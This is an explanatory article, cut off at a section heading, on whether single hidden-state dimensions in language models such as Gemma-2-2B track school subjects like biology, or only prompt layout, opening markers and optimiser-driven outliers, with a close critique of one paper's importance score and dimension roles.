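# Subject-specific dimensions in language models, and how to tell subject knowledge from prompt format

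## What is an activation dimension, and what would make one a "biology dimension"?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Nearly all current models are transformers, which hold a long list of numbers for each piece of text and revise that list layer by layer before making a prediction. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One claim is that single positions in the list specialise in school subjects, so that one number is high for biology and another for mathematics. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) argued for such positions in *Embracing Anisotropy*, based mainly on multiple-choice exam questions. To judge the claim, we need to know how a transformer builds the list and decide what must be true of a position for it to count as a "biology dimension".

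### From tokens to hidden states

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. Common words become single tokens, rare words are split into fragments, and punctuation and line breaks get their own tokens. An embedding table then gives each token a starting list of numbers. The list is the same length for every token in a given model. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, it has 2,304 numbers.

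The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In the standard arrangement, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out in detail, each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings information to each token from the tokens before it, and a causal mask shuts out the tokens that come later. The feed-forward block, also called the MLP, works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the list. Each one reads a rescaled copy, computes an output of the same length and adds it to what was already there:

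new hidden state = old hidden state + block output

The hidden state is the list of numbers for one token after a given layer. Every block adds to the same running total, which researchers call the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it as the transformer's main communication channel. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's hidden state into a score for every item in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

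Because of the causal mask, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the tokens before it. If two prompts open with the same eleven words, the model computes the same hidden states for those words, whatever follows.

A dimension is one fixed position in the list. Dimension 334 of Gemma-2-2B has its own value, usually called an activation, for every token after every layer. For a prompt of 100 tokens, each layer therefore outputs 230,400 numbers, 100 of which are activations of dimension 334. A single activation reported for a dimension on a biology question is an average over tokens, and usually over layers as well, and the kind of average affects the result.

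### Directions, neurons and features

A direction is a weighted combination of dimensions. Its value is the sum of the 2,304 numbers, each multiplied by its weight. A dimension is the special case where one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. If a model stored "this text is about biology" as small amounts across 500 dimensions, it would have a clear biology direction but no biology dimension.

The architecture of language models gives reason to expect features to be represented as directions. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that attention and the output layer read the residual stream through linear maps (weighted sums). It concludes that a feature passing through these interfaces must occupy a stable subspace, meaning a direction or a small bundle of directions. This argument gives no reason to expect the subspace to line up with a single coordinate.

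An MLP neuron is different from a dimension of the hidden state, although people often confuse the two. Inside the feed-forward block, the model expands the hidden state into a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and compresses the result back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 neurons across all layers of Gemma-2-2B, or 104 for every dimension of the hidden state. The nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so individual neurons matter to the computation, and there is good evidence that many of them are interpretable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed only about 100 neurons to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors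 in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that treats neurons as detectors of textual patterns. These findings don't apply to the coordinates of the hidden state, so a neuron that fires on the names of enzymes is not evidence of a "biology dimension" in the residual stream.

Sparse autoencoder features are directions that a second network has learned. Researchers train this network to rebuild the hidden state from a large set of directions, with a penalty or a cap that keeps most of them at zero for any given token. The set contains more directions than the hidden state has dimensions, so they cannot all be independent axes. This method requires a separate round of training. Single dimensions are appealing in large part because anyone who can run the model can read them directly.

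### Why a single coordinate should mean nothing

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, gave the standard argument against reading meaning into coordinates. Take a rotation R, a matrix that turns the whole space without stretching it, and replace every hidden state h by R·h. A block that used to read the state through a matrix W now reads it through W·Rᵀ. Because Rᵀ undoes R, the block receives W·Rᵀ·R·h = W·h, exactly what it received before. A block that used to write an output now writes the rotated output, so the sums stay consistent. The rescaling before each block divides by the overall length of the list, treated as a vector, and rotation does not change length. (Many models also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale at this point, but that scale can move into the next matrix.)

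The rotated model gives the same output as the original for every input, but its coordinate 334 is a weighted sum of all 2,304 old coordinates. *ARO* (2026) states the exact condition for this, which is that the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix must share the same R. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) extends the point from rotations to any invertible change of coordinates, for an idealised class of networks.

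If the coordinates produced by training were arbitrary, a feature would be spread over all of them, with a typical share of 1/√d on each, where d is the number of dimensions. With 2,304 dimensions, √d is 48, so a feature of size 480 would have a value of around 10 on every coordinate, and none would stand out.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) examined nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small research model, and found that their coordinate systems differed, to a first approximation, by a random rotation. So the number 334 identifies a particular dimension in only one trained model. A researcher looking for its counterpart in another model has to search by the dimension's behaviour.

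### Why trained models have outlier coordinates anyway

In practice, some coordinates do stand out. Elhage and colleagues examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 dimensions reached values above 6 or below -6. The researchers also measured kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy a distribution's tails are, which should be 3 if no coordinate is special. The kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same hidden states.

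They then tested possible causes. The outliers remained after they removed the coordinate-dependent part of the normalisation step. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, which was evidence against the limited precision of computer arithmetic as the cause. Models trained with random rotations between the layers and the residual stream learned as well as ordinary ones, so transformers evidently do not need special coordinates. The remaining candidate was Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters during training.

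Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each parameter and uses it to scale that parameter's step. Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that squaring entry by entry does not commute with rotation. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes. If the gradient on two parameters is (3, 4), Adam's first step is about the same size on both, so it runs along the diagonal (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam steps along (1, 0), the direction of the gradient. Plain gradient descent follows the gradient in both cases.

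Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam was the cause. Caples and Neuhaus tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, though Adam needed about 16 times fewer steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a similar ordering with GPT-2 models: kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with the related RMSProp and about 3 with gradient descent. The same channels stood out on every input they tried, so they suspected that these channels were a by-product of the optimiser and corresponded to nothing meaningful in the text.

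These models are small, but Adam is widely used in large ones too. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) surveyed leading language models and found that every disclosed optimiser was a variant of Adam or of the newer Muon. The optimiser probably doesn't fully explain the large activations, though. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with an additional normalisation step after each block, the largest activation dropped from 3,818 to 520, and predictions got no worse. *S2D* (2026) holds that the dominant directions in a model encode meaningful content, while their extreme magnitudes are mostly artefacts of optimisation. If so, a coordinate can be large because of Adam and still carry information, so its size alone doesn't show whether it is meaningful.

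In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call the most extreme values massive activations. They loosely define these as values above 100 that are also around 1,000 times the median or more. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among about 40,000 values in a hidden layer. These were always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2.

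These values hardly vary with the text. Setting all four to zero cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their usual average left it at 68.94%. They behave like a constant that the rest of the network relies on, so they cannot be used to distinguish biology from law. They also differ from outlier dimensions in the wider sense, which have high values on many tokens. By a common definition, LLaMA2-7B has ten outlier dimensions, and neither 1415 nor 2533 is among them.

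Massive activations on the first token are mostly due to its position. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed vocabulary items in turn at the start of the input in seven models. Over 98% of the items produced massive activations there, but the same items rarely did so later in the input. The first token has nothing before it to attend to, so the attention block applies the same fixed transformation in every prompt and pushes the token towards a trigger in an early feed-forward block. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger to a single channel in that block's input, number 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Massive activations appeared even though their inputs were random strings of tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, dimension 334 reaches about 2,044 on the marker that opens every input, and one value that large can dominate an average over a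 whole prompt.

### What a biology exam prompt contains

The exam questions in this research come mostly from MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, provided at least 100 test questions per subject. It left the wording of the prompt largely open, according to *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024), but prompts now commonly open with a line that names the subject and end with "Answer:". *LAG-MMLU* (2025), a version for Latvian and Giriama, uses this layout too.

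One of the high school biology prompts in Roh and colleagues' paper asks which of four statements about lipids is wrong. Its parts have the following word counts.

| Part of the prompt | Content | Words | Biological words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject header | "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about high school biology." | 12 | 1 |
| Instruction | Reply with one letter | 8 | 0 |
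| Question | Which statement about lipids is not correct | 10 | 1 |
| Option letters | A, B, C, D | 4 | 0 |
| Option texts | Statements on fatty acids, steroids and phospholipids | 44 | 13 |
| Answer cue | "Answer:" | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 79 | 15 |

The count is generous, since it includes "molecules", "saturated" and "acid", which a chemistry exam would use just as often. Adding the "head" and "tails" of the phospholipid would bring it to 17, which still leaves more than 60 of the 79 words that are not biological terms. The model also receives about two dozen tokens for punctuation, line breaks and the opening marker, and the tokenizer splits a few of the longer terms into several tokens. Roughly four fifths of the tokens therefore have nothing to do with biology.

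A token's hidden state can reflect the text before it. "Answer:" is not a biological expression, but the model predicts the letter from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so that state must contain some information about the question. Attention can carry information from the word "biology" in the header to every token after it. If a dimension has a high value on "room temperature" in one of the options, the cause could be the discussion of lipids, the header, or the position inside a multiple-choice option.

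The corresponding mathematics prompts have the same header and instruction as the biology prompts except for one word, so every prompt in a comparison of the two subjects is labeled with its subject near the top. A dimension could separate the two sets of prompts perfectly by responding to that label.

### Four meanings of "biology dimension"

In the weakest sense, a biology dimension detects a label, meaning that its value responds to the word "biology". To test this, one would replace or delete that word in the header, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged and check whether the value changes. The word should also affect the value outside exams, for example in a sentence about the opening hours of a biology building.

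A dimension might instead respond to biological vocabulary, such as "mitochondria", "glycerol" or "enzyme". Showing this would require testing prompts without the subject header, using terms that were not used to choose the dimension. It would also require a comparison with equally rare technical terms from other fields. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* mentions a strong correlation between the size of outlier dimensions and how often a token occurs in training data, so a dimension that seems to respond to biology may only be responding to rare words.

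Tracking the topic is more demanding. The dimension should have a high value on any text about biology, including an exam question, an encyclopaedia paragraph or a child's question about why leaves turn brown, even if the text contains no technical terms. It should have a low value when biological words have another meaning, as in "computer virus" or "prison cell". Testing this requires texts on each subject in each format, because otherwise a difference between formats can be mistaken for a difference between subjects. Even if a dimension meets all these conditions, the model might not use it. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on hidden states, can often recover information that the model doesn't use when it answers.

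The strongest claim about a biology dimension is that the model depends on it to answer biology questions but not other questions. Observation alone cannot establish this. It requires changing the dimension's value during a run and measuring the effect on accuracy, which should fall sharply in biology and only slightly elsewhere. The drop in biology should also exceed the drop from disturbing other dimensions of similar size, since disturbing just four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B was enough to ruin performance on everything. Replacing the value with its average, as well as with zero, would help to separate the loss of information about biology from the loss of a constant that the network depends on. The damage must also appear when the model answers in its own words, because disturbing a dimension that only helps it produce a single letter after "Answer:" would lower exam scores but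 leave its knowledge of biology intact.

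## How did researchers find dimensions that seem tied to a subject?

In an ACL 2026 paper, Roh and colleagues proposed that a coordinate becomes extreme because it has specialised in some kind of content. Most earlier researchers had treated these outlier coordinates as artefacts, to suppress or leave in place. If Roh and colleagues are right, a researcher can find subject dimensions by running the model on exam questions from one subject and noting which coordinates have the largest values, without first training a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

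### Prompts and models

Roh and colleagues used the 57 subjects of MMLU, where high school biology and college biology are separate subjects. For each subject, they drew 100 prompts from the test questions, using 50 to identify dimensions and the other 50 to measure accuracy. They mostly analyzed the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. They repeated the search for subject dimensions in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and added Qwen-3-8B and OLMo-2-1B for some of the accuracy tests.

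Before examining single dimensions, the researchers checked whether hidden states differ between subjects at all. They plotted the hidden states of prompts from 14 high school subjects with t-SNE, a method that places points on a flat map so that near neighbours stay together. The prompts formed a separate cluster for each subject at layers 2, 8 and 19. This is weak evidence on its own, since the subject header alone could produce the clusters. A t-SNE map also discards the original coordinates, so a cluster could come from one dimension or from hundreds.

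### The three-sigma test

Roh and colleagues compared high school biology prompts with high school mathematics prompts to find dimensions that might explain these clusters. They count a dimension as active on a prompt if its value is more than three standard deviations (3σ) above or below the mean. In a normal distribution, about 3 values in 1,000 are that far from the mean, which would be about six of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. A dimension's activity rate is the percentage of a subject's prompts on which it is active. A dimension active on 45 of 50 biology prompts and 20 of 50 mathematics prompts would have rates of 90% and 40%. The researchers call a dimension discriminative if its two rates differ by more than 30 percentage points.

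Dimensions 682 and 1261 were active much more often on biology prompts, and dimensions 987 and 1046 on mathematics prompts. With 50 prompts per subject, the difference between two rates has a standard error of at most 10 percentage points, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

The three-sigma rule comes from earlier research on outliers. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) applied it to the weights of BERT, an older language model. They looked for dimensions whose learned scale and offset in the normalisation step were both at least 3σ from the mean in at least half of the layers. Roh and colleagues cite the rule from *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties*, in which Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2025) also applied it to the learned scales. A dimension that passes such a test is an outlier of the trained model, whatever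 the prompt. Roh and colleagues instead applied the rule to activations, which depend on the prompt, so they could compare subjects.

The researchers do not specify which values the mean and standard deviation cover, but they probably cover all 2,304 dimensions on the same prompt. If so, the magnitudes reported for biology imply a standard deviation of about 3 and a threshold of about 9. Dimension 682 has an average magnitude of 11 in biology, only slightly above that threshold. A dimension that averaged 11 in one subject and 8 in another could be active on most prompts in the first and on few in the second. A 30-point gap in the activity rate could therefore reflect a modest difference in the underlying values.

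### The importance score

The three-sigma test always needs a second subject for comparison. For the main method, Roh and colleagues wanted a score that they could compute from one subject's prompts:

sⱼ = (1/L) Σₗ (1/N) Σₙ |(1/T) Σₜ h(l, n, t, j)|

Here h is the value of dimension j on token t of prompt n after layer l. For each prompt and layer, the researchers average the dimension's values over all T tokens and take the absolute value of that average. They then average the results over the N prompts and then over the L layers. They rank all dimensions by this score and call the top 100, which is 4.3% of the total in Gemma-2-2B, the subject's domain-critical dimensions.

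The example below uses made-up numbers for three dimensions, two layers and two prompts of three tokens each. Each cell lists the three token values, then the absolute value of their average.

| Dimension | Layer 1, prompt 1 | Layer 1, prompt 2 | Layer 2, prompt 1 | Layer 2, prompt 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5, −7, −6 → 6 | −4, −4, −4 → 4 | −9, −6, −9 → 8 | −5, −6, −7 → 6 | 6 |
| B | 30, 0, 0 → 10 | 30, 0, 0 → 10 | 30, 0, 0 → 10 | 30, 0, 0 → 10 | 10 |
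| C | 12, −12, 0 → 0 | 9, −9, 3 → 1 | 12, −9, −9 → 2 | 15, −12, 0 → 1 | 1 |

B ranks first, although its value is the same on both prompts and comes entirely from the first token. A scores well because its values are steadily negative. C's values swing widely from token to token, but it scores lowest because the positive and negative values largely cancel before the absolute value is taken. If C were high on biological terms and low on everything else, the score would not show it.

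In the real data for high school biology, the top dimension scores 115.16, compared with an average of 1.17 across all dimensions. Scores drop steeply to 16.96 at rank 5 and 10.97 at rank 10. The score is 1.88 at rank 100 and 1.51 at rank 200, so the cut-off at 100 does not mark a natural boundary between special and ordinary dimensions.

Dimension 535 resembles B in the example. Its value, averaged over the layers, is 932 on the opening marker and no more than 16 on any other token in the two biology prompts that the researchers print in full. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the marker alone would add about 9 to the average. Dimension 535 ranks sixth for biology, where scores lie between 11 and 17, so much of its rank comes from the marker, which is identical in every prompt of every subject.

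The rankings for different subjects also overlap heavily. Eight of the ten highest-ranked dimensions for biology are also in the top ten for mathematics: 334, 1393, 1645, 1068, 1570, 535, 1807 and 1824. The other two are 2106 and 682 for biology, and 987 and 1046 for mathematics. The lists overlap because the formula measures how large a dimension is on a subject's prompts, not how much larger it is there than elsewhere. "Domain-critical" therefore doesn't mean "specific to the domain". The evidence for calling these dimensions "critical" comes from masking, which means setting a dimension to zero during a run. The top 100 dimensions for a subject include about 89% of the ten or so whose masking most harms performance on that subject.

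### Which roles do the authors assign?

To interpret the dimensions, Roh and colleagues looked at the tokens on which each one has its highest values, averaged over the layers. They first read individual prompts. Then they took the 100 tokens with the highest values in a subject and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort them into categories such as biological term, number, variable or common word. They left special tokens such as the opening marker out of this second step. These are the roles they propose for Gemma-2-2B:

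| Dimension | Rank | Proposed role | The 100 highest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 334 | 1 in biology, mathematics, chemistry and computer science | Topic marker | 84% biological on biology prompts, 53% mathematical on mathematics prompts, 64% and 44% for the other two subjects |
| 2106 | 7 in biology | Biology vocabulary | 73% biological on biology prompts, 54% general on mathematics prompts |
| 1046 | 8 in mathematics | Numbers and symbols | 34% numbers and 19% variables on mathematics prompts, 44% general on biology prompts |
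| 987 | 8 in chemistry | Chemical substances | 41% chemical on chemistry prompts |
| 1807 | 6 in computer science | Terms and symbols in code | 27% from computer science, 33% punctuation |

The researchers describe other high-ranking dimensions as following grammar words (dimension 1068) or the question's instructions and layout (dimension 1645). These descriptions are relevant to whether the method finds subjects or exam formats.

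Dimension 2106 is the strongest candidate for a biology dimension. Its highest values fall on "ATP", "respiration", "phosphorylation", "ADP" and "NAD" in a question about cellular respiration, and on "acids", "glycerol" and "fatty" in the question about lipids. In other biology prompts it responds to "mitochondria" and "X chromosome". None of these words appears in the header. They have little in common besides the subject, so 2106 can't be a detector for one term or narrow topic.

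Dimension 334, by contrast, has nearly the same value on such words whatever the subject. Its value is 147.3 on "biology" and 146.6 on "mathematics" in the header, 148.3 on "lipids", and 142.6 on "probability". The researchers call it a "macro-level domain classifier". It may well pick out words that indicate a text's subject, but identifying the subject requires the words themselves, because the value is too similar for biology and mathematics to distinguish them.

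Dimension 1046 is odder because its values are negative on almost the whole prompt. In a mathematics question about the area of a triangle, its highest value is 0.4, on the digit 2, and its tenth highest is already −6.3. It comes closest to zero on the digits. It ranks high for mathematics because the ranking takes the absolute value of its negative average, but its role as a number detector is based on the few tokens that pull that average up. Its high importance score is therefore no evidence that it detects numbers. It may still do so, since a dimension that rises from −10 to 0 on digits carries as much information about them as one that rises from 0 to 10.

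Dimension 682 is one of the two examples of a dimension that is more often active in biology, but none of its ten highest tokens in the lipids question is a biological term. After the opening marker, its highest values are on "with", "the" and "that". Dimension 987 is more often active in mathematics than in biology, but Roh and colleagues assign it a role in chemistry. A dimension's apparent role depends on which subject's prompts a researcher inspects.

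The researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to favor subject categories whenever a token was relevant to one, even if the token was only a fragment of a word. This probably raised the percentages of biological and mathematical tokens. For instance, they count "roots" as a biological term, though it is also used in algebra. They also interpret dimension 2106's 54% share of general tokens in mathematics as a loss of its biological focus, but mathematics questions contain hardly any biological terms, so no dimension could have a high share of them there.

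Comparing variances avoids this problem because it uses the values themselves. Roh and colleagues measured how much three dimensions vary within each of three high school subjects.

| Dimension | Mathematics | Biology | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1046 (mathematics) | 92.03 | 59.70 | 73.47 |
| 2106 (biology) | 33.50 | 80.48 | 56.06 |
| 1807 (computer science) | 56.72 | 57.07 | 105.10 |

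Each dimension varies most in its own subject. The difference is clearest for 2106, whose variance in biology is 2.4 times its variance in mathematics. For 1046, the variance in mathematics is only 1.5 times the variance in biology. All three dimensions also vary noticeably outside their own subjects, and 2106 varies a good deal in computer science, where biological vocabulary is unlikely to be the reason. A dimension would have high variance in a subject if it responded to some of the subject's tokens and not others, but also if the prompts in that subject were more varied in notation or layout.

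### Are there counterparts in other models?

Dimension numbers do not carry over from one model to another, so Roh and colleagues applied the importance score again and checked the highest-ranked dimensions for similar behaviour.

| Model | Topic marker | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 334 | 2106 (73% biological terms) | 1046 (34% numbers) |
| Gemma-2-9B | None reported | 3033 (64% biological terms), 79 | 2685 (73% numbers), 1132 |
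| Llama-3.1-8B | 4055 | 3516 (33% biological terms) | 1298 (42% numbers) |

In Gemma-2-9B, dimension 3033 has high values on "ATP", "homeostasis" and "metabolism", and dimension 79 on "lipids", "vaccination" and "lymphocytes". On mathematics prompts, 51% of the tokens with the highest values in dimension 3033 are general words and another 18% are variables. Dimension 2685 detects numbers more cleanly than any dimension the researchers found in the smaller model. The pattern is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, from a different company. Dimension 4055 ranks fifth in both subjects and has high values on "mathematics" and "biology", much as dimension 334 does. Biological terms make up only a third of the tokens with the highest values in dimension 3516, even with a classifier that favours them.

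These results make it unlikely that the behaviour of dimensions 334 and 2106 is a quirk of one training run. They are weaker evidence of how common such dimensions are, because the researchers picked their main examples to illustrate a variety of roles and did not say what would have counted as a failure to replicate. Biology prompts contain many biological terms, so anyone who inspects the top dozen or so dimensions on them has a fair chance of finding one with high values on some of those terms.

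### The search for subject neurons

Earlier researchers had looked for units tied to a task or subject, but mostly among MLP neurons and weights. The closest precedent in the hidden state is *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, by Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023). They fine-tuned models on a language task, then tried to do the task by applying a threshold to one coordinate, the outlier dimension with the highest variance. In GPT-2, this reduced performance by only about 3% on most tasks. It failed on most tasks in several other models, including BERT, RoBERTa and Pythia-70M. A single coordinate can therefore hold nearly all the information a task requires, at least in some models and after training on that task.

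Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, studied school subjects more directly, using 552 MMLU questions from six high school subjects, including biology and mathematics. To reduce the influence of the exam format, they wrote three prompt templates and shuffled the answer options. For each neuron in Llama-2-7B, they estimated how much the probability of the correct letter changes as the neuron's value rises from zero to its actual level. They gave less weight to neurons that recurred across many questions and removed those that appeared for more than 30% of the questions. Many of the removed neurons promoted option letters, punctuation and words such as "and".

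Their test compares a set of neurons' effect on the questions used to find them with their effect on questions from unrelated fields. A ratio of 1 between the two effects means the neurons are not subject-specific.

| How the neurons were chosen | Ratio when doubled | Ratio when set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Full method, common neurons left in | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Highest activation | 1.0 | 1.0 |

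The last row is relevant to Roh and colleagues' method, which also selects by magnitude. Choosing the most active neurons yielded no subject specificity. This is a reason not to infer specificity from magnitude, but it doesn't refute their method, because hidden-state dimensions may behave differently from neurons. Even with the full method, Chen and colleagues found considerable overlap between subjects, more than between languages.

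Researchers also had to remove shared components to isolate weights specific to mathematics. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) scored each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input. They took the highest-scoring weights for mathematical word problems and removed any that also scored high on reading comprehension or general knowledge. They then set the remaining weights to zero in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-2B. The models could no longer solve the word problems, while their performance on other tasks fell about as much as it did when random weights were deleted. When the researchers also zeroed the shared weights, performance on the other tasks collapsed too.

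Two further studies tested neurons by intervening on them. *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments on Llama-2-7B and Bloom-7B1 that silenced task-specific neurons or trained only those neurons. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a single "STEM neuron" in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Fixing its value changed the model's output 3.57 times as much on science and technology questions as on social science questions. The researchers found it by testing neurons one at a time, so part of that ratio may come from picking the most extreme case out of many.

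More recent work supports the idea that different subjects activate partly different neurons. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the 500 most active neurons in each layer for the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. In Qwen2.5-3B, related subjects shared more of these neurons than unrelated ones did, most distinctly in the middle layers, but even dissimilar subjects had many in common.

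Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied four broader domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and reasoning about the physical world. To control for prompt format, they wrote pairs of prompts for each of 46 tasks. The prompts in a pair used the same template but differed in one detail that changed the answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers then looked for the neurons responsible for the difference, which excluded neurons that respond only to the template. When they replaced the values of a task's most important neurons with those from the other prompt in the pair, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains, averaged over six models.

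In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how content and format affect which neurons contribute most. They studied six mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. For text from fields such as mathematics and medicine, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most. Two samples from the same field shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different fields shared 15–24%. They also compared multiple-choice questions with free-text tasks, keeping the category of content the same. Averaged over several selection sizes, two samples in the same format shared 61–67% of their neurons, while a multiple-choice sample and a free-text sample shared only 35%.

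## Do those dimensions respond to the subject or to the layout of the prompt?

Roh and colleagues published enough detail for readers to check their interpretations. For each of the ten highest-ranked dimensions, they list the ten tokens with the highest values in two biology prompts and two mathematics prompts. The biology questions are about cellular respiration and lipids, and the mathematics questions are about the tens digits of random integers and the area of a triangle. All four prompts have the same header, apart from the subject's name, and the same instruction to answer with a single letter.

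Eight dimensions appear in both subjects' top tens. The table compares their highest tokens, leaving out the opening marker. The fourth column gives the role Roh and colleagues propose for each dimension, and the last column is an interpretation based only on the tokens.

| Dimension | Biology prompts | Mathematics prompts | Authors' role | Interpretation from the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 334 | "biology", "lipids", "Krebs" | "mathematics", "probability", "area" | Topic marker | Header and content words |
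| 1393 | All values negative | All values negative | None | Unclear from high values |
| 1645 | "Answer", "questions", "must" | "Answer", "questions", "must" | Task structure | Exam format |
| 1068 | "the", "is", "of" | "the", "a", "are" | Function words | Grammar |
| 1570 | "energy", "phase", "packed" | "integers", "tens", "sides" | None | Content words in any subject |
| 535 | No value above 16 | No value above 14 | None | Opening marker |
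| 1807 | "Answer", "answers", line breaks | "Answer", "answers", line breaks | Terms and symbols in code | Mostly exam format |
| 1824 | "questions", "choice", "respond" | "questions", "choice", "respond" | None | Mostly exam format |

None of the eight looks like a biology dimension, although all of them rank in the top ten for biology.

### Dimensions that follow layout and grammar

Roh and colleagues recognise that some of their dimensions have little to do with a subject. They describe dimension 1645 as following the structure of the multiple-choice task "rather than biological content". It ranks third in both subjects, and its value on "questions" in the header is 49.4 in all four prompts. Of the ten tokens with its highest values in the respiration prompt, only "cellular" comes from the question itself. Dimension 1824 behaves similarly, though the researchers assign it no role. In the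 same prompt, the tokens with its highest values all come from the header and the instruction, as far as they can be identified.

Dimension 1068, which ranks fourth in both subjects, has its highest values on function words such as "the" and "of". In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight models. In most of the models, these dimensions helped to predict frequent words such as "the", whatever the text was about. This is only a partial precedent, because Gemma-9B was one of the exceptions and because predicting a word is different from responding to it in the input. Still, the study shows that a dimension can have extreme values on most inputs because it does a general job unrelated to any subject.

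It is less clear what dimension 1807 responds to. Roh and colleagues present it as a computer science dimension, and its highest tokens on computer science prompts include variable names such as "newList" and "resultList". But on all four biology and mathematics prompts, its highest token is "Answer", followed by "answers" and "questions", and most of the others are line breaks and brackets.

Code contains many line breaks and brackets, so a dimension that follows the layout of a text would rank high on questions that include code. Its values would also vary more on those questions than on biology questions, as the values of dimension 1807 do. Layout doesn't explain the variable names as easily, and the dimension may well respond to both code and layout. Computer science questions without code would help separate the two, as would text from another field with many brackets and line breaks.

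### The subject's name in the header

Dimension 334, the proposed topic marker, has high values on almost every token. Its average magnitude on biology prompts is 115. Excluding the first two tokens, the average is roughly 90 to 105, assuming the dimension keeps the same sign across layers. "Biology" in the header reaches 147, about one and a half times that average.

Some words unrelated to the topic have values close to those of topic words. In the lipids question, "hydrophobic" has 123.7 and "the" has 120.8. "School" in the header has 131.3 in every prompt, higher than "triangle" in the question about a triangle. The dimension tends to be higher on content words than on other words, but it is only a weak signal of what the text is about.

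The header may also have inflated the 84% share of biological terms among the 100 highest-valued tokens for dimension 334. Every biology prompt opens with the same words, so "biology" in the header has exactly the same value in each prompt. Roh and colleagues don't specify whether a repeated token counts once or every time it occurs. If every occurrence counts, a set of 50 prompts would supply 50 copies of "biology", which could fill half the list. They note that "chemistry" is the most frequent token among the highest values for chemistry, which suggests that repeats do count.

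The label could also have a less visible effect, by changing the hidden states of the words after it. The four prompts allow a small test of this. The instruction "You must respond with a single alphabet character" comes right after the header and before the question, so up to the end of the instruction the prompts differ only in the name of the subject. Any difference in the values on the instruction must come from that name.

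| Token | Dimension | Both biology prompts | Both mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "questions" (before the subject's name) | 1645 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| "must" (after it) | 1645 | 45.3 | 43.3 |
| "with" (after it) | 1645 | 47.0 | 45.7 |
| Blank line (after it) | 1807 | 30.6 | 29.6 |
| "respond" (after it) | 1824 | 29.7 | 30.1 |

The subject's name changes the values on neutral words by up to 2, even in dimensions that mostly follow the format. This is small for a dimension with values around 45, but it would matter further down the ranking. For biology, the 50th-ranked dimension scores 2.95 and the 100th scores 1.88. If the subject's name shifted a dimension by 1 across the whole prompt, that could decide whether the dimension counts as critical for a subject. The effect may fade as the prompt goes on, but the published lists are too short to show whether it does.

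A shift of this kind is not evidence that the dimension responds to biological content, because the same shift would appear if the header labeled a French history question as biology. It is a response to the subject in one sense, since the word "biology" in the header affects how the model processes the text that follows.

### The opening marker and the length of the prompt

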